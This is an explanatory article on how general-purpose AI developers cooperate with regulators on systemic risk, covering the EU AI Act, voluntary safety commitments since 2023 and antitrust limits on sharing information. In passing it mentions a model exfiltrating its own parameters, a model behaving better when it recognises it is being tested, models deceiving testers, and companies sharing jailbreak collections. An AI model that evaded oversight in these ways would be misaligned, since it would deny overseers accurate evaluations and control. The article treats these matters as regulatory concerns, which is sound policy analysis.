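# Duties of general-purpose AI providers to cooperate with regulators on systemic risk

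## What cooperation on systemic risk means and who owes it

A small number of companies develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, which power products such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Cooperation on systemic risk is the work these companies do with governments, outside researchers and one another to find and limit large-scale harm from such models. Some of this work rests on public promises the companies have made since 2023, and some is required by law. The European Union's AI Act has obliged the companies to cooperate with regulators since August 2025, and since August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has had the power to fine those that do not.

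When a company finds that its model is dangerous, or loses control of it, whom it must tell and what it must show them depend on where it offers the model, how capable the model is, and what has happened. A company with one of the most capable models on the EU market must report a serious incident to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such companies. A company that offers its model only outside the EU generally owes the Commission nothing under the AI Act, though other laws may bind it. If a company's own tests show that a model could help someone build a weapon, that is not yet an "incident" in the legal sense. The company must assess and reduce the risk, and the regulator will probably learn of the finding from the company's paperwork, if at all.

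### Models, providers and the market

*Article 3* of the EU AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that developers can build into many different products. Because this definition leaves much open to argument, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) provide a rule of thumb. A model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (arithmetic steps, the usual measure of training compute) and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A model that only transcribes speech or plays chess does not qualify, even with ten times that compute. The guidelines do not bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

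The duties fall on the provider, meaning the company that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name, whether or not it charges for the model. If one firm commissions a model from another and releases it, the commissioning firm is the provider. A developer who uploads a model to somebody else's online repository remains the provider. The duties apply wherever the company is based, and most of the companies concerned are not European. The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) named Google, OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and Mistral, and only Mistral is European. A firm that modifies another company's model can also become a provider, but in the Commission's view only if the change is significant. The rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute, and the Commission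 acknowledged in 2025 that few modifications came near that threshold.

Most of these duties arise when a provider places a model on the market, which means first making it available in the EU, for distribution or use, in the course of business. The provider can do this through a download, a chatbot, a phone app or an API (the interface through which other companies' software calls a model). If a developer sells its model only in the United States, and a customer there builds it into a product for Europe, the European Commission treats the developer as the provider unless the developer has clearly ruled out use in the EU. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that publishes a guide to the Act, finds this interpretation convincing but notes that nobody has yet confirmed it in practice.

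Providers' duties are harder to determine for unreleased models. The Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, yet some of its duties plainly begin earlier. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers from March 2025, points out that providers must assess risks stemming from a model's development and must notify the Commission of a powerful model before they finish training it. It reads these early duties as covering models that a company intends to place on the market. The guidelines count a model's life from an even earlier point, the start of its large pre-training run, which is the main stage of training. A company therefore cannot treat everything before launch as private. The text is much less clear about what a company owes for a model that it never means to sell, or for one that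 goes wrong in a test months before release.

### Systemic risk and the compute line

The legal term "systemic risk" is narrower than the ordinary phrase, which could describe almost any widespread harm. It covers risks that are specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread at scale through the products built on a model. Officials give the example of a model that makes chemical or biological weapons easier to develop. The European Commission's page about the guidelines also includes "loss of control over the model".

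A provider owes the heavier set of duties if its model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models of the day. This is a moving target and an awkward one to measure. The lawmakers therefore added a shortcut, which stands in *Article 51*, in the European Commission's edition: the law presumes that a model has such capabilities when its training took more than 10^25 operations. For a standard language model, training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of training tokens (the word fragments it learns from). Huawei's Pangu Team (2025), in *Pangu Ultra*, described a model with 135 billion parameters and 13.2 trillion tokens of pre-training data, which lands just above the line:

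6 × 135 billion × 13.2 trillion ≈ 1.07 × 10^25 operations

The factor of six is an approximation. Each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model processes a token and about four more when the training procedure works out how to correct the model. The research group Epoch AI puts the same model at 1.1 × 10^25. Huawei would owe the EU duties only if it supplied the model there, but the example is useful because the model is so close to the threshold. The European Commission accepts estimates accurate to within 30 percent, so if a provider reported 1.07 × 10^25, the true figure could be between about 0.75 × 10^25 and 1.4 × 10^25, above or below the threshold. Under the Commission's working assumptions about Nvidia's H100 chips, 10^25 operations take around 5.6 million chip-hours.

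The count includes fine-tuning and the computing that a company uses to generate private synthetic training data, including samples it throws away. It excludes safety tests and the training of a larger "parent" model from which a company distils a smaller one. The exclusion of parent models looks like a weakness, since a distilled model can inherit a good deal of ability from its parent while only a fraction of the computing is counted.

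A company that crosses the threshold, or learns that it will, must notify the Commission within two weeks. It may argue that its model is an exception, but it bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. It cannot rely on its safeguards to make this case, because in the Commission's view a model with good safeguards still poses the risk they are meant to manage.

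The threshold is outdated. Epoch AI's list, which runs to about mid-2025, identified 33 publicly disclosed models above it and 22 more that Epoch could not rule out. Many of the figures for individual models are inferred from test scores, a method that Epoch found to be off by a factor of 2.2 on average. In April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens more models to pass the threshold within months and reported that the Commission had not committed to updating it, despite urging from experts and EU governments. The Digital Omnibus, the package of amendments to the Act that the EU adopted in 2026, left the threshold unchanged.

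A compute threshold can also miss models that deserve attention. The Commission may designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could designate ESM3, a protein model trained with about 10^24 operations. The argument relies partly on the type of data the model takes in and puts out, which is among the criteria for designation, and it seems sound as a reading of the power to designate. But ESM3 must first count as general-purpose, which is harder to show because the Commission's rule of thumb is based on language, images or video.

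### The authorities on the other side

The AI Office is the main EU authority for general-purpose models. Legally, the office is the Commission itself, which alone enforces these duties. A panel of 60 independent scientists advises the office and can formally alert it to a systemic risk.

National authorities play a supporting role and mostly supervise finished products, such as a hiring tool built on a general-purpose model. Providers must still give them technical documentation on request. As the Future of Life Institute explains, a national authority that cannot complete an investigation because it lacks information about the underlying model can also ask the Commission to use its powers on the authority's behalf.

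State testing institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, employ technical staff who test models by agreement with the companies. They may know a model far better than a regulator does, but their access depends on that agreement, which does not give them authority to supervise the companies.

### Four forms of cooperation

Whoever the counterpart is, a provider can cooperate by handing over documents, giving access to a model, reporting incidents, or changing its conduct on request.

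Documents are the easiest form of cooperation to provide. Under the AI Act, a provider must keep an up-to-date technical file on how it trained and tested a model, including the test results, ready for the AI Office. Companies also voluntarily publish or share safety reports. An outside reader of such a file learns what the company chose to test and how it described the results, but may find it very hard to spot omissions.

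With access to the model, outside testers can ask it their own questions and check the company's account against what they see. But a company that says it "gave the government access" could mean different levels of access. A tester who uses the same interface as any customer may find only that the safeguards work, whereas one with a version stripped of safeguards can find out what the model is able to do without them.

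Regulators rely on the company to report incidents because it will often be the only party that knows about them. The Act defines a serious incident as an event or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to a person's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Lawmakers wrote that list for AI products. When the European Commission applied it to models, it added serious cybersecurity breaches, expressly including the "(self-)exfiltration" of a model's parameters. Copying the model out of the company's computers is therefore a reportable incident, whether a thief or the model itself does it, even if nobody is hurt. A company can much more easily keep quiet about a near miss that involves no breach and no harm.

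The last form of cooperation is the most burdensome for companies. A regulator or testing institute asks for a stronger safeguard, a delay, a narrower release or a withdrawal, and the company complies or refuses. The other three forms give the authority information about a risk, but only this one reduces it, so a long record of sharing documents and allowing tests is weak evidence of safety if the company never changed anything as a result.

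### Collaboration across sectors

The cooperation described so far is between a company and a public body. Cross-sector collaboration also includes rival developers, industries that use the models, researchers, civil society groups and governments, which work together on shared problems, for instance by agreeing on test methods or warning each other about a newly discovered attack. Nearly 1,000 stakeholders took part in drafting the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. Such participants can criticise a company or decline to work with it, but they generally cannot order it to do anything. Business customers are a partial exception, because a provider must give documentation to companies that build on its model, and those companies may complain to the AI Office about suspected breaches.

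Competition law can hinder cooperation between AI developers. It restricts agreements between competitors, and a joint decision to hold back a product could look like a cartel whatever its motive. In September 2026, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted an antitrust waiver so that developers could coordinate on safety, and also wanted evaluation by third parties. Constantin replied that Europe had put much of this into law a year earlier. That is fair with respect to outside scrutiny, but the AI Act requires each provider to cooperate with the authorities, which a company can do without speaking to a competitor.

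### What makes a duty binding

A binding duty needs a legal text that sets it out, an authority that can demand compliance, and a sanction for refusal. In the EU the text is *Article 53* (European Commission edition), whose third paragraph requires providers to "cooperate as necessary" with the Commission and national authorities. Providers have owed this duty since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not take enforcement action for the first year. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

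A voluntary commitment has none of the three. No law requires a company to make it, and no authority can fine the company merely for breaking it. The code of practice falls in between. Companies are free not to sign it, but the Commission may reduce a signatory's fine for measures it has carried out under the code. Formal technical standards would have a stronger legal effect, because a company that met them would be presumed to comply with the law. None exist for general-purpose models, and according to *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament research service briefing updated in October 2026, the Commission had not yet asked for any.

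Promises can also have legal effects that the company did not intend, mainly through consumer-protection law. In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive business practices, and the agency has long used it against companies that broke their published privacy promises. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive applies to traders that advertise their adherence to a code of conduct and then ignore it, provided that the commitment was firm and verifiable and the breach is likely to affect what consumers buy. A company that tells customers that outside experts test every model before release, and then skips the test, may have made an unlawful statement even though no law required the test. A promise to "work with governments on safety" carries much less legal risk, because it is hard to say what would make it false. A successful case would punish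 the company for misleading its customers, but it would not necessarily give a safety regulator the test results or access to the model.

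## Company promises to governments and to each other, 2023 to early 2025

AI developers made promises to governments and to each other before any law obliged them to cooperate with a regulator. Governments drafted or brokered four sets of these promises between July 2023 and May 2024, and the largest developers set up their own arrangement for warning one another. No authority is responsible for filling gaps in these texts, so anyone judging whether a company kept its promises must work out from the exact wording what would count as a breach.

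### The White House commitments, July 2023

In July 2023 seven American companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) accepted eight commitments brokered by the Biden administration. Eight more firms, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, joined later, according to the Longterm Wiki. The full text is in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). In the second commitment, the companies agree to "work toward information sharing among companies and governments" about safety risks, dangerous or emerging capabilities, and attempts to get around safeguards.

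"Work toward" commits the companies only to making an effort. The one concrete action they promised is to "establish or join a forum or mechanism" for developing shared standards and good practice. Such a forum "can facilitate" the sharing of information, but the commitment does not require members to share any. The companies also agreed to engage closely with governments, academics and civil society "as appropriate", which lets them judge what is appropriate.

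If a signatory had found in late 2023 that its newest model gave real help to someone trying to grow a dangerous pathogen, it could have joined a forum and attended every meeting without telling the government or its competitors. Another commitment required a public report on each significant new model, including the safety tests, but only "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose". The company might well have been right to decide that publishing this result was irresponsible, but it had not promised to tell anyone privately instead.

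The commitments were also narrow in scope. Those concerning particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than the industry frontier at the time, for which the text gives GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples. A company that only matched GPT-4 did not have to report on its model or have it tested externally. The text set no deadline and named no government office to receive information. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, but did not specify whose regulations. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required some reporting to the US government.

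PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* noted at the time that the companies had accepted some third-party oversight, but that the commitments did not specify who would audit the companies or hold them to account. The White House itself described the commitments as a first step toward binding obligations. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, took the same view in CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

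### The Hiroshima code and its questionnaire

Three months later the G7, a group of seven large democracies that meets together with the EU, issued the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*. This code had wider coverage but even less commitment from companies. The governments wrote it and called on developers to follow it, but nobody signed it.

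The code's fourth action is to "work towards responsible information sharing and reporting of incidents". Unlike the White House text, the code mentions incidents and gives examples of what to share, including evaluation reports and information on dangerous capabilities, whether or not the developer intended them. The recipients are other developers, governments, civil society, academia and the public. But the code sets no deadline, developers should share with public authorities only "as appropriate", and all such reporting "should safeguard intellectual property rights". A developer that regarded its test methods as proprietary could therefore keep an evaluation report to itself and still claim to follow the code. It could also describe an incident without the technical detail that another developer would need to prevent a repeat.

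Under the first action in the G7 code, developers also "commit to work in collaboration with relevant actors across sectors" on reducing risks, "in particular systemic risks". The G7 did not define "systemic risks". The closest the code comes to a definition is an entry in its list of dangers, which describes an event that sets off a chain reaction affecting as much as a whole city or field of activity.

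For more than a year, nobody had a way to compare what companies did under the code. In February 2025 the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, launched a questionnaire for that purpose. OECD (2025) named thirteen companies that had pledged to complete it, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Seven of the thirteen were Japanese, and Meta, Mistral and xAI were not on the list. The first reports were due by 15 April 2025, and the OECD published responses from 19 companies that month, according to *Reporting Framework*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* counts 25 reports from the first round. According to OECD (2026), more than 50 companies had pledged to take part by May 2026, when the OECD released a shorter version for smaller firms.

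In these reports, companies describe their own practices. A developer explains its mechanism for reporting incidents but need not list the incidents. The OECD publishes the answers, which is useful to anyone comparing companies, but CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* notes the OECD's warning that listing a company does not mean endorsing or certifying it.

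### Bletchley and the promise of government testing

Reports and forums leave outsiders dependent on what a company chooses to write. The British government's summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 was supposed to let governments test the models themselves. On its second day, ten companies and company units (Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI) met leaders from ten countries and the EU. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records what they agreed.

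The document is an unsigned statement by the chair of the meeting. The participants "recognised the importance" of bringing governments and developers together to test the next generation of models for national security, safety and societal risks, and acknowledged that this testing should happen before and after release. The governments recognised "their increasing role for seeing that external evaluations are undertaken" on models developed in their own countries, and said they planned to invest in the staff and science to do this.

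The statement does not commit any company to handing over a model, so a company could have declined every request for early access without contradicting it. It also does not specify which version testers would get, how long before release they would get it, or what would happen if they found something alarming. The closest it comes to a timetable is that the UK's new AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute) was to build its testing process in time for the models due in 2024.

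News reports described stronger commitments. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*, looking back six months later, said firms had agreed to open their models to the British institute for testing before deployment. The published statement contains no such undertaking, though companies may have given such assurances elsewhere, and some later gave access under separate agreements with testing institutes. A UK government press release more carefully presented the outcome as governments accepting a role, so that companies would no longer be solely responsible for determining whether their models were safe. That is a fair description of what changed, though governments still need companies to give them access.

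Unlike the other texts, Bletchley's covered sharing test results between countries. The governments again said only that they planned to pass results, where they could do so safely, to other countries in which a company would deploy the model. Had this worked as described, a country with no AI developers or testing staff could have learned of a dangerous finding from the US or UK government.

### What the Seoul signatories could keep back

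The promises that the UK and South Korean governments announced in May 2024 had a deadline and named their signatories. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy of the text in a database of AI policy documents, lists sixteen signatories. Nine were American, consisting of the seven companies from the first White House round plus IBM and xAI. The others were Cohere of Canada, Mistral AI of France, Naver and Samsung Electronics of South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai of China. Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai joined in February 2025 (MLex, 2025).

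Each of the original sixteen signatories promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. In it, a company sets out the threshold at which a model's risks would become intolerable and what it would do as a model approached that threshold. The signatories also promised that, "in the extreme", they would not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the threshold. This is the strongest promise in the four texts, although each company sets its own threshold, with outside input, and decides whether its model has reached it.

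The Seoul wording on cooperation is weaker. Signatories affirmed that they would "work toward information sharing", a phrase from the White House commitments, but without specifying, as those commitments had, what would be shared or with whom. They also promised to be publicly transparent about how they carried out their commitments, except where this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit".

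Both grounds for withholding information, increased risk and commercial sensitivity, are sensible. Publishing the exact prompts that led a model to explain how to make a nerve agent would give them to people who might want to make one, and few companies would publish their training methods. But the wording of the exception leaves unclear whether the proportionality test applies to both grounds or only to the commercial one. If it applies only to the commercial one, a company may withhold anything that would increase risk even slightly. On either reading, the company decides whether the exception applies, and outsiders cannot check that decision without seeing what was withheld.

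The drafters foresaw this problem and provided for private disclosure. Companies "should still share" more detailed information with "trusted actors, including their respective home governments or appointed body, as appropriate". So a company that kept a dangerous test result out of its public report would be expected to show it to a trusted actor. But the wording here is "should", whereas the main commitments use "will". The company also chooses its trusted actors, and "as appropriate" lets it decide that it is not yet time to share.

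The text defines a company's home government as that of the country where it has its headquarters. For OpenAI and Anthropic this is the United States, for Mistral France, and for Zhipu China. The British government, which co-hosted the summit and had the best-known testing institute, was not entitled to an American company's findings under this clause unless the company chose to treat it as a trusted actor. The same was true of the European Commission and of every country that uses these models without producing any. One argument for the arrangement is that a company can more safely share secrets about weapons with its own government than with twenty. But the systemic risks described earlier spread through products sold everywhere, and under this clause a company need share information about them with one government at most.

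In the last commitment, signatories agreed to explain "how, if at all," governments, civil society, academics and the public take part in assessing the risks of their models and in checking that the company follows its own framework. A company could comply fully by stating that it involves none of them. Publishing that admission would have some limited value, because customers, journalists and legislators could ask about it, but the commitment does not give outsiders any access.

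The deadline makes one part of the Seoul text easy to check. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, compared companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found that twelve of the twenty companies that had signed by December 2025 had published one.

### Sharing between rivals

The White House commitments required companies to establish or join a forum, and in the same month, July 2023, several of them founded the Frontier Model Forum. The members of this industry body are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its founding mandate was to set up trusted and secure ways for companies, governments and other stakeholders to share safety information.

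It took twenty months for the members to sign an agreement on how to do this. In the meantime the Forum arranged for researchers at one company to alert their counterparts at others, for example when Anthropic published several ways of "jailbreaking" models (getting them to ignore their safeguards). Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, from March 2025, describes a year of work by the members' experts and lawyers to define what they would share and to put legal protections in place. They settled on three categories:

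- **Vulnerabilities**, meaning flaws in a model that somebody could exploit, such as a jailbreak or a way of corrupting its training data.
- **Threats**, meaning attempts to break into or manipulate a model, with details of who is behind them and how they work.
- **Capabilities of concern**, meaning abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, advanced cyberattacks, or acting autonomously.

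The agreement allows members to share information but does not require them to. Shared information passes confidentially through the Frontier Model Forum's own legal and technical infrastructure to the teams working on the problem at the other firms. Those teams may use it only for listed purposes. The Forum's May 2026 policy brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, lists nine, all related to safety and security. A company that receives a rival's collection of jailbreaks may test its own model against them, strengthen its filters, or generate training examples that teach the model to refuse, but it may not use them to make a more capable product.

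The Frontier Model Forum has published little about how its members have used the agreement. Its February 2026 *Progress Update* reports that members exchanged security vulnerabilities, repositories of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and used the channel to develop guidance and test datasets for prompts with both harmless and dangerous uses in biology and cybersecurity. The May brief adds that the sharing led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member firms. That may well be true, but outsiders have to rely on the members' account, because neither document gives a count of the items shared or an example of a flaw that one company fixed because another had warned it.

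The press has reported one use of the channel. *Frontier Model Forum*, a commentary that relays Bloomberg's reporting, describes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google using the Forum in April 2026 to share methods of detecting "adversarial distillation" by Chinese firms, in which a competitor asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Distillation costs the companies money as well as weakening national security, so this exchange is poor evidence of what they would share if a warning helped only the public.

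Just Security, a law and policy journal, noted in August 2026 that the Forum's members included no startups and did not include SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Mistral and the Chinese developers are not members either, nor are governments. In early 2026 the Forum planned to try sharing information with other leading developers first. In May it was still "exploring" what it might share with government partners, almost three years after receiving a mandate that mentioned governments. Chris Meserole, the Forum's director, told a congressional hearing in June that it informs the public through its website and keeps a private channel for information on capabilities, vulnerabilities and threats (Meserole, 2026).

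### Where competition law draws the line

Lawyers spent a year on the agreement partly because its signatories compete with each other. The US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and EU law has a similar prohibition. American courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, without considering their benefits. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits.

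Sharing information about a jailbreak carries little antitrust risk. If one developer finds a string of text that makes several companies' models give instructions for a nerve agent, it can send the string to the others, and each can test its own model and decide how to repair it. Customers get safer products, and no company learns a rival's prices or agrees on when to release anything. In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 already protects some exchanges of this kind by letting companies share information about cyber threats without antitrust liability. ArcaMax reported in June 2026 that the Act's long-term renewal was stuck in Congress. The Act may also not cover exchanges about models that give advice on biological weapons or deceive their testers, because these are hard to describe as cyber threats.

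If the same companies agreed to hold back their next models for six months while they improved their safeguards, customers would have to wait for a better product because competitors had agreed to delay it. A safety argument may not help in court. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger. One antitrust expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks the case arguably prevents courts from weighing safety against lost competition at all.

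In September 2026 four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, accusing them of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, which could harm paying subscribers, AP reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, they based the complaint on the companies' public statements. Anthropic's Amodei had said that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that his company would not wait for one. The plaintiffs must prove that the companies made an agreement, because firms that independently reach the same decision do not break the law. Even so, the case gives company lawyers a reason to object when executives discuss safety timetables with competitors.

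The Forum's third category probably lies between these examples. A developer that tells rivals what its unreleased model can do in biology gives them a useful warning but also reveals how far its research has got, and a competitor might change its own release date in response. The limits on use in the members' agreement reduce this danger but don't remove it, because members cannot forget what they have learned about a rival's progress.

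### Proposals for a safe harbour

Companies that are unsure about a planned exchange can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter or the Federal Trade Commission for an advisory opinion. Just Security objects that the answer often takes months, which is too slow when a warning is urgent. It cites the lack of a coordinated response to distillation as an example of fear of antitrust law preventing useful work. That example is weaker if the reports of sharing in April are right, but it still applies to SpaceXAI and the smaller firms, which cannot share through the Forum.

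An amendment from members of Congress, published in June by the House Rules Committee (2026), would have given companies a narrow "affirmative defence" if they were sued over an exchange of information. A company would have escaped liability if it proved, on the balance of probabilities, that it had acted in good faith and solely for a permitted purpose. Price-fixing, dividing up markets, boycotts and exchanges of information about prices or costs would have remained illegal. A bipartisan bill of July 2026 is similar. It would protect the sharing of information and assistance against specific dangers, such as the theft, distillation or weaponisation of American models by adversaries, according to a summary from Senator Adam Schiff's office, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). Companies would have to notify the Justice Department in writing before any coordinated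 action and would bear the burden of proof. Google endorsed the bill, according to Senator Jim Banks's office (2026).

This bill would protect the exchange about a jailbreak, at least where a foreign adversary might exploit it. The summary lists no protection for coordination on anything else, so an agreement to delay a release would remain as risky as before. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, some companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broader exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown, and the administration saw this as an attempt to shut out competitors. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported an attempt to pass an exemption in a larger bill. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, dismissed the companies' request as a ruse.

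Almost all the experts consulted by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, from across the political spectrum, also opposed a special antitrust exemption, but many wanted prompt guidance from the agencies. One noted that industries have long adopted anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate about a waiver implies. This seems right for technical warnings, which six direct competitors have exchanged since 2025 under an agreement their lawyers approved. Official guidance would mainly help companies that can't afford a year of legal drafting.

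One of the Chamber's experts suggested a standard-setting organisation, which could work within existing law. OpenAI confirmed in September 2026 that it was working on one with Anthropic and Google (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). It would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the private body that polices American stockbrokers. According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, the companies planned to launch it by early 2027 without government oversight. By contrast, a federal agency supervises the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, and brokers who deal with the public generally have to join it.

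### How much promises can do

Supporters of voluntary cooperation can point to its speed. The White House commitments applied from the day the companies made them, two years before the EU's first duties for these companies took effect. But promises to set something up took longer to fulfil. The Forum's members took twenty months to agree on sharing information, and the questionnaire for the Hiroshima code came out more than a year after the code itself.

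Promises can also cover companies in many countries more easily than laws can. The EU can regulate only what reaches its market, while the Seoul text has signatories from the United States, Canada, France, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and China. No binding instrument on AI safety has a comparable list. But by METR's count, none of the three Chinese signatories had published a safety policy by the end of 2025, and neither had Mistral.

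In its May brief, the Forum argues that companies will share less if they fear that a disclosure will bring a penalty, a lawsuit or a commercial disadvantage. It recommends keeping voluntary exchanges separate from compulsory incident reports, so that an engineer can mention a worrying near miss without setting off a legal process. This is plausible, and it would help with the near misses that, as described earlier, the AI Act's reporting duty mostly leaves out. The Forum speaks for companies that would bear the cost of broader reporting rules, so it has an obvious interest in this conclusion. However, it argues for having both channels and describes them as complementary. A legislature could protect voluntary warnings and still require companies to report serious incidents.

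Critics reply that a company is least likely to be candid when the information would damage it most. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) wrote to the US Senate with Consumer Reports, the Future of Life Institute and other groups. The groups acknowledged that voluntary transparency had improved but complained that companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models. They wanted mandatory safety standards and independent audits because voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to".

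The wording of the four texts supports them on this point. Each text lets the company judge what is appropriate to share, and none gives a government the right to have its questions answered. Even the Seoul safety frameworks, the firmest of the promises, can be revised. The signatories reserved the right to change their approach as the science developed, provided that they explained the change publicly, so a company could raise a threshold it found inconvenient without breaking its promise.

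## The cooperation duty in the EU AI Act, 2024

The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, gave public authorities a right to answers, which the voluntary texts did not. One sentence in Article 53 states the general duty to cooperate. Other articles set out what a company must report without being asked, what the European Commission may demand, and how much it can fine a company that refuses.

### One sentence, read closely

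Article 53(3) requires providers of general-purpose AI models to "cooperate as necessary with the Commission and the national competent authorities" when those bodies exercise their competences and powers under the Act.

Every provider of a general-purpose model owes this duty, including open-source developers, whether or not the model carries systemic risk. If developers give away a model without systemic risk and publish its parameters and architecture, the Act excuses them from keeping a technical file for regulators and from appointing a representative in the EU. But the European Commission's guidelines (2025) do not list the cooperation duty in Article 53(3) among the exemptions. A small laboratory that gives its model away might therefore have no technical file to hand over but still have to answer regulators' questions.

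Providers owe this duty only to the Commission and the authorities each EU country has designated under the Act. A provider that ignores a letter from the UK AI Security Institute, a customer or a member of the scientific panel does not breach it.

The Act requires providers to cooperate "as necessary", whereas the voluntary texts said "as appropriate" and let the company decide what was appropriate. What is necessary depends on the authority's task, so the authority judges it first, and the EU courts can review that judgement. For example, a Commission official checking a company's security needs to know which employees can copy the model's parameters, but would struggle to justify demanding next year's price list.

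The closing words limit the duty to work that the AI Act gives the authority, so a tax office cannot rely on it, and neither can the Commission's competition officials when they review a merger. "Competences" is broader than "powers" and plausibly covers the AI Office's everyday monitoring, much of which consists of informal questions. National authorities will rely on the duty less often, because *Article 88*, as reprinted by activeMind.legal, leaves enforcement of the rules on models to the Commission.

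None of this amounts to a general duty to volunteer information. A company's researchers might discover in a routine test that their new model behaves better when it recognises that it is being tested. If no authority has asked about this, Article 53(3) alone probably does not oblige the company to tell anyone, because no authority is doing anything that the company could cooperate with. If ongoing monitoring were enough to trigger the duty, as a regulator could argue, even the smallest provider would have to report whatever an official might want to know, and the detailed reporting duties elsewhere in the Act would have little purpose. The Commission's non-binding guidelines say that the AI Office "expects proactive reporting" from providers of models with systemic risk, but they present this as part of how those providers show that they meet their other duties.

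### What providers must report unprompted

*Article 52* contains the earliest duty to volunteer information, which is to notify the European Commission. The two-week deadline can expire before training begins, because the Commission expects companies to estimate their computing needs before the large pre-training run. If a company settles on 10 January on a run of 2.3 × 10^25 operations, it must notify the Commission by 24 January, even if training doesn't start until March. It must give the estimate to two significant figures and explain how it calculated it. A company whose plan falls below the threshold should keep tracking the model's total compute, since later training can push the same model over it.

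If a provider fails to notify the Commission of a model with systemic risk and the Commission learns of it, the Commission can designate the model itself. A provider that disagrees with a designation can request a reassessment after six months at the earliest, and only with new reasons. The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk. Notifications mainly cover how much computing went into a model and include very little about what the model can do.

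Article 54 requires a provider based outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative inside it before placing a model on the EU market. The representative checks that the technical file exists, keeps a copy for ten years, and gives the AI Office information on a reasoned request. If the representative believes the provider is breaking its duties, it must resign and tell the AI Office why. This could in theory give the AI Office an early warning, but the provider chooses the representative and controls most of what the representative sees.

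The heavier duties apply only to models with systemic risk. Under the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, an annotated copy of the provision, a provider must:

- test the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial tests in which people try to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks from its development, release and use;
- protect the model and the machines that hold it against attack;
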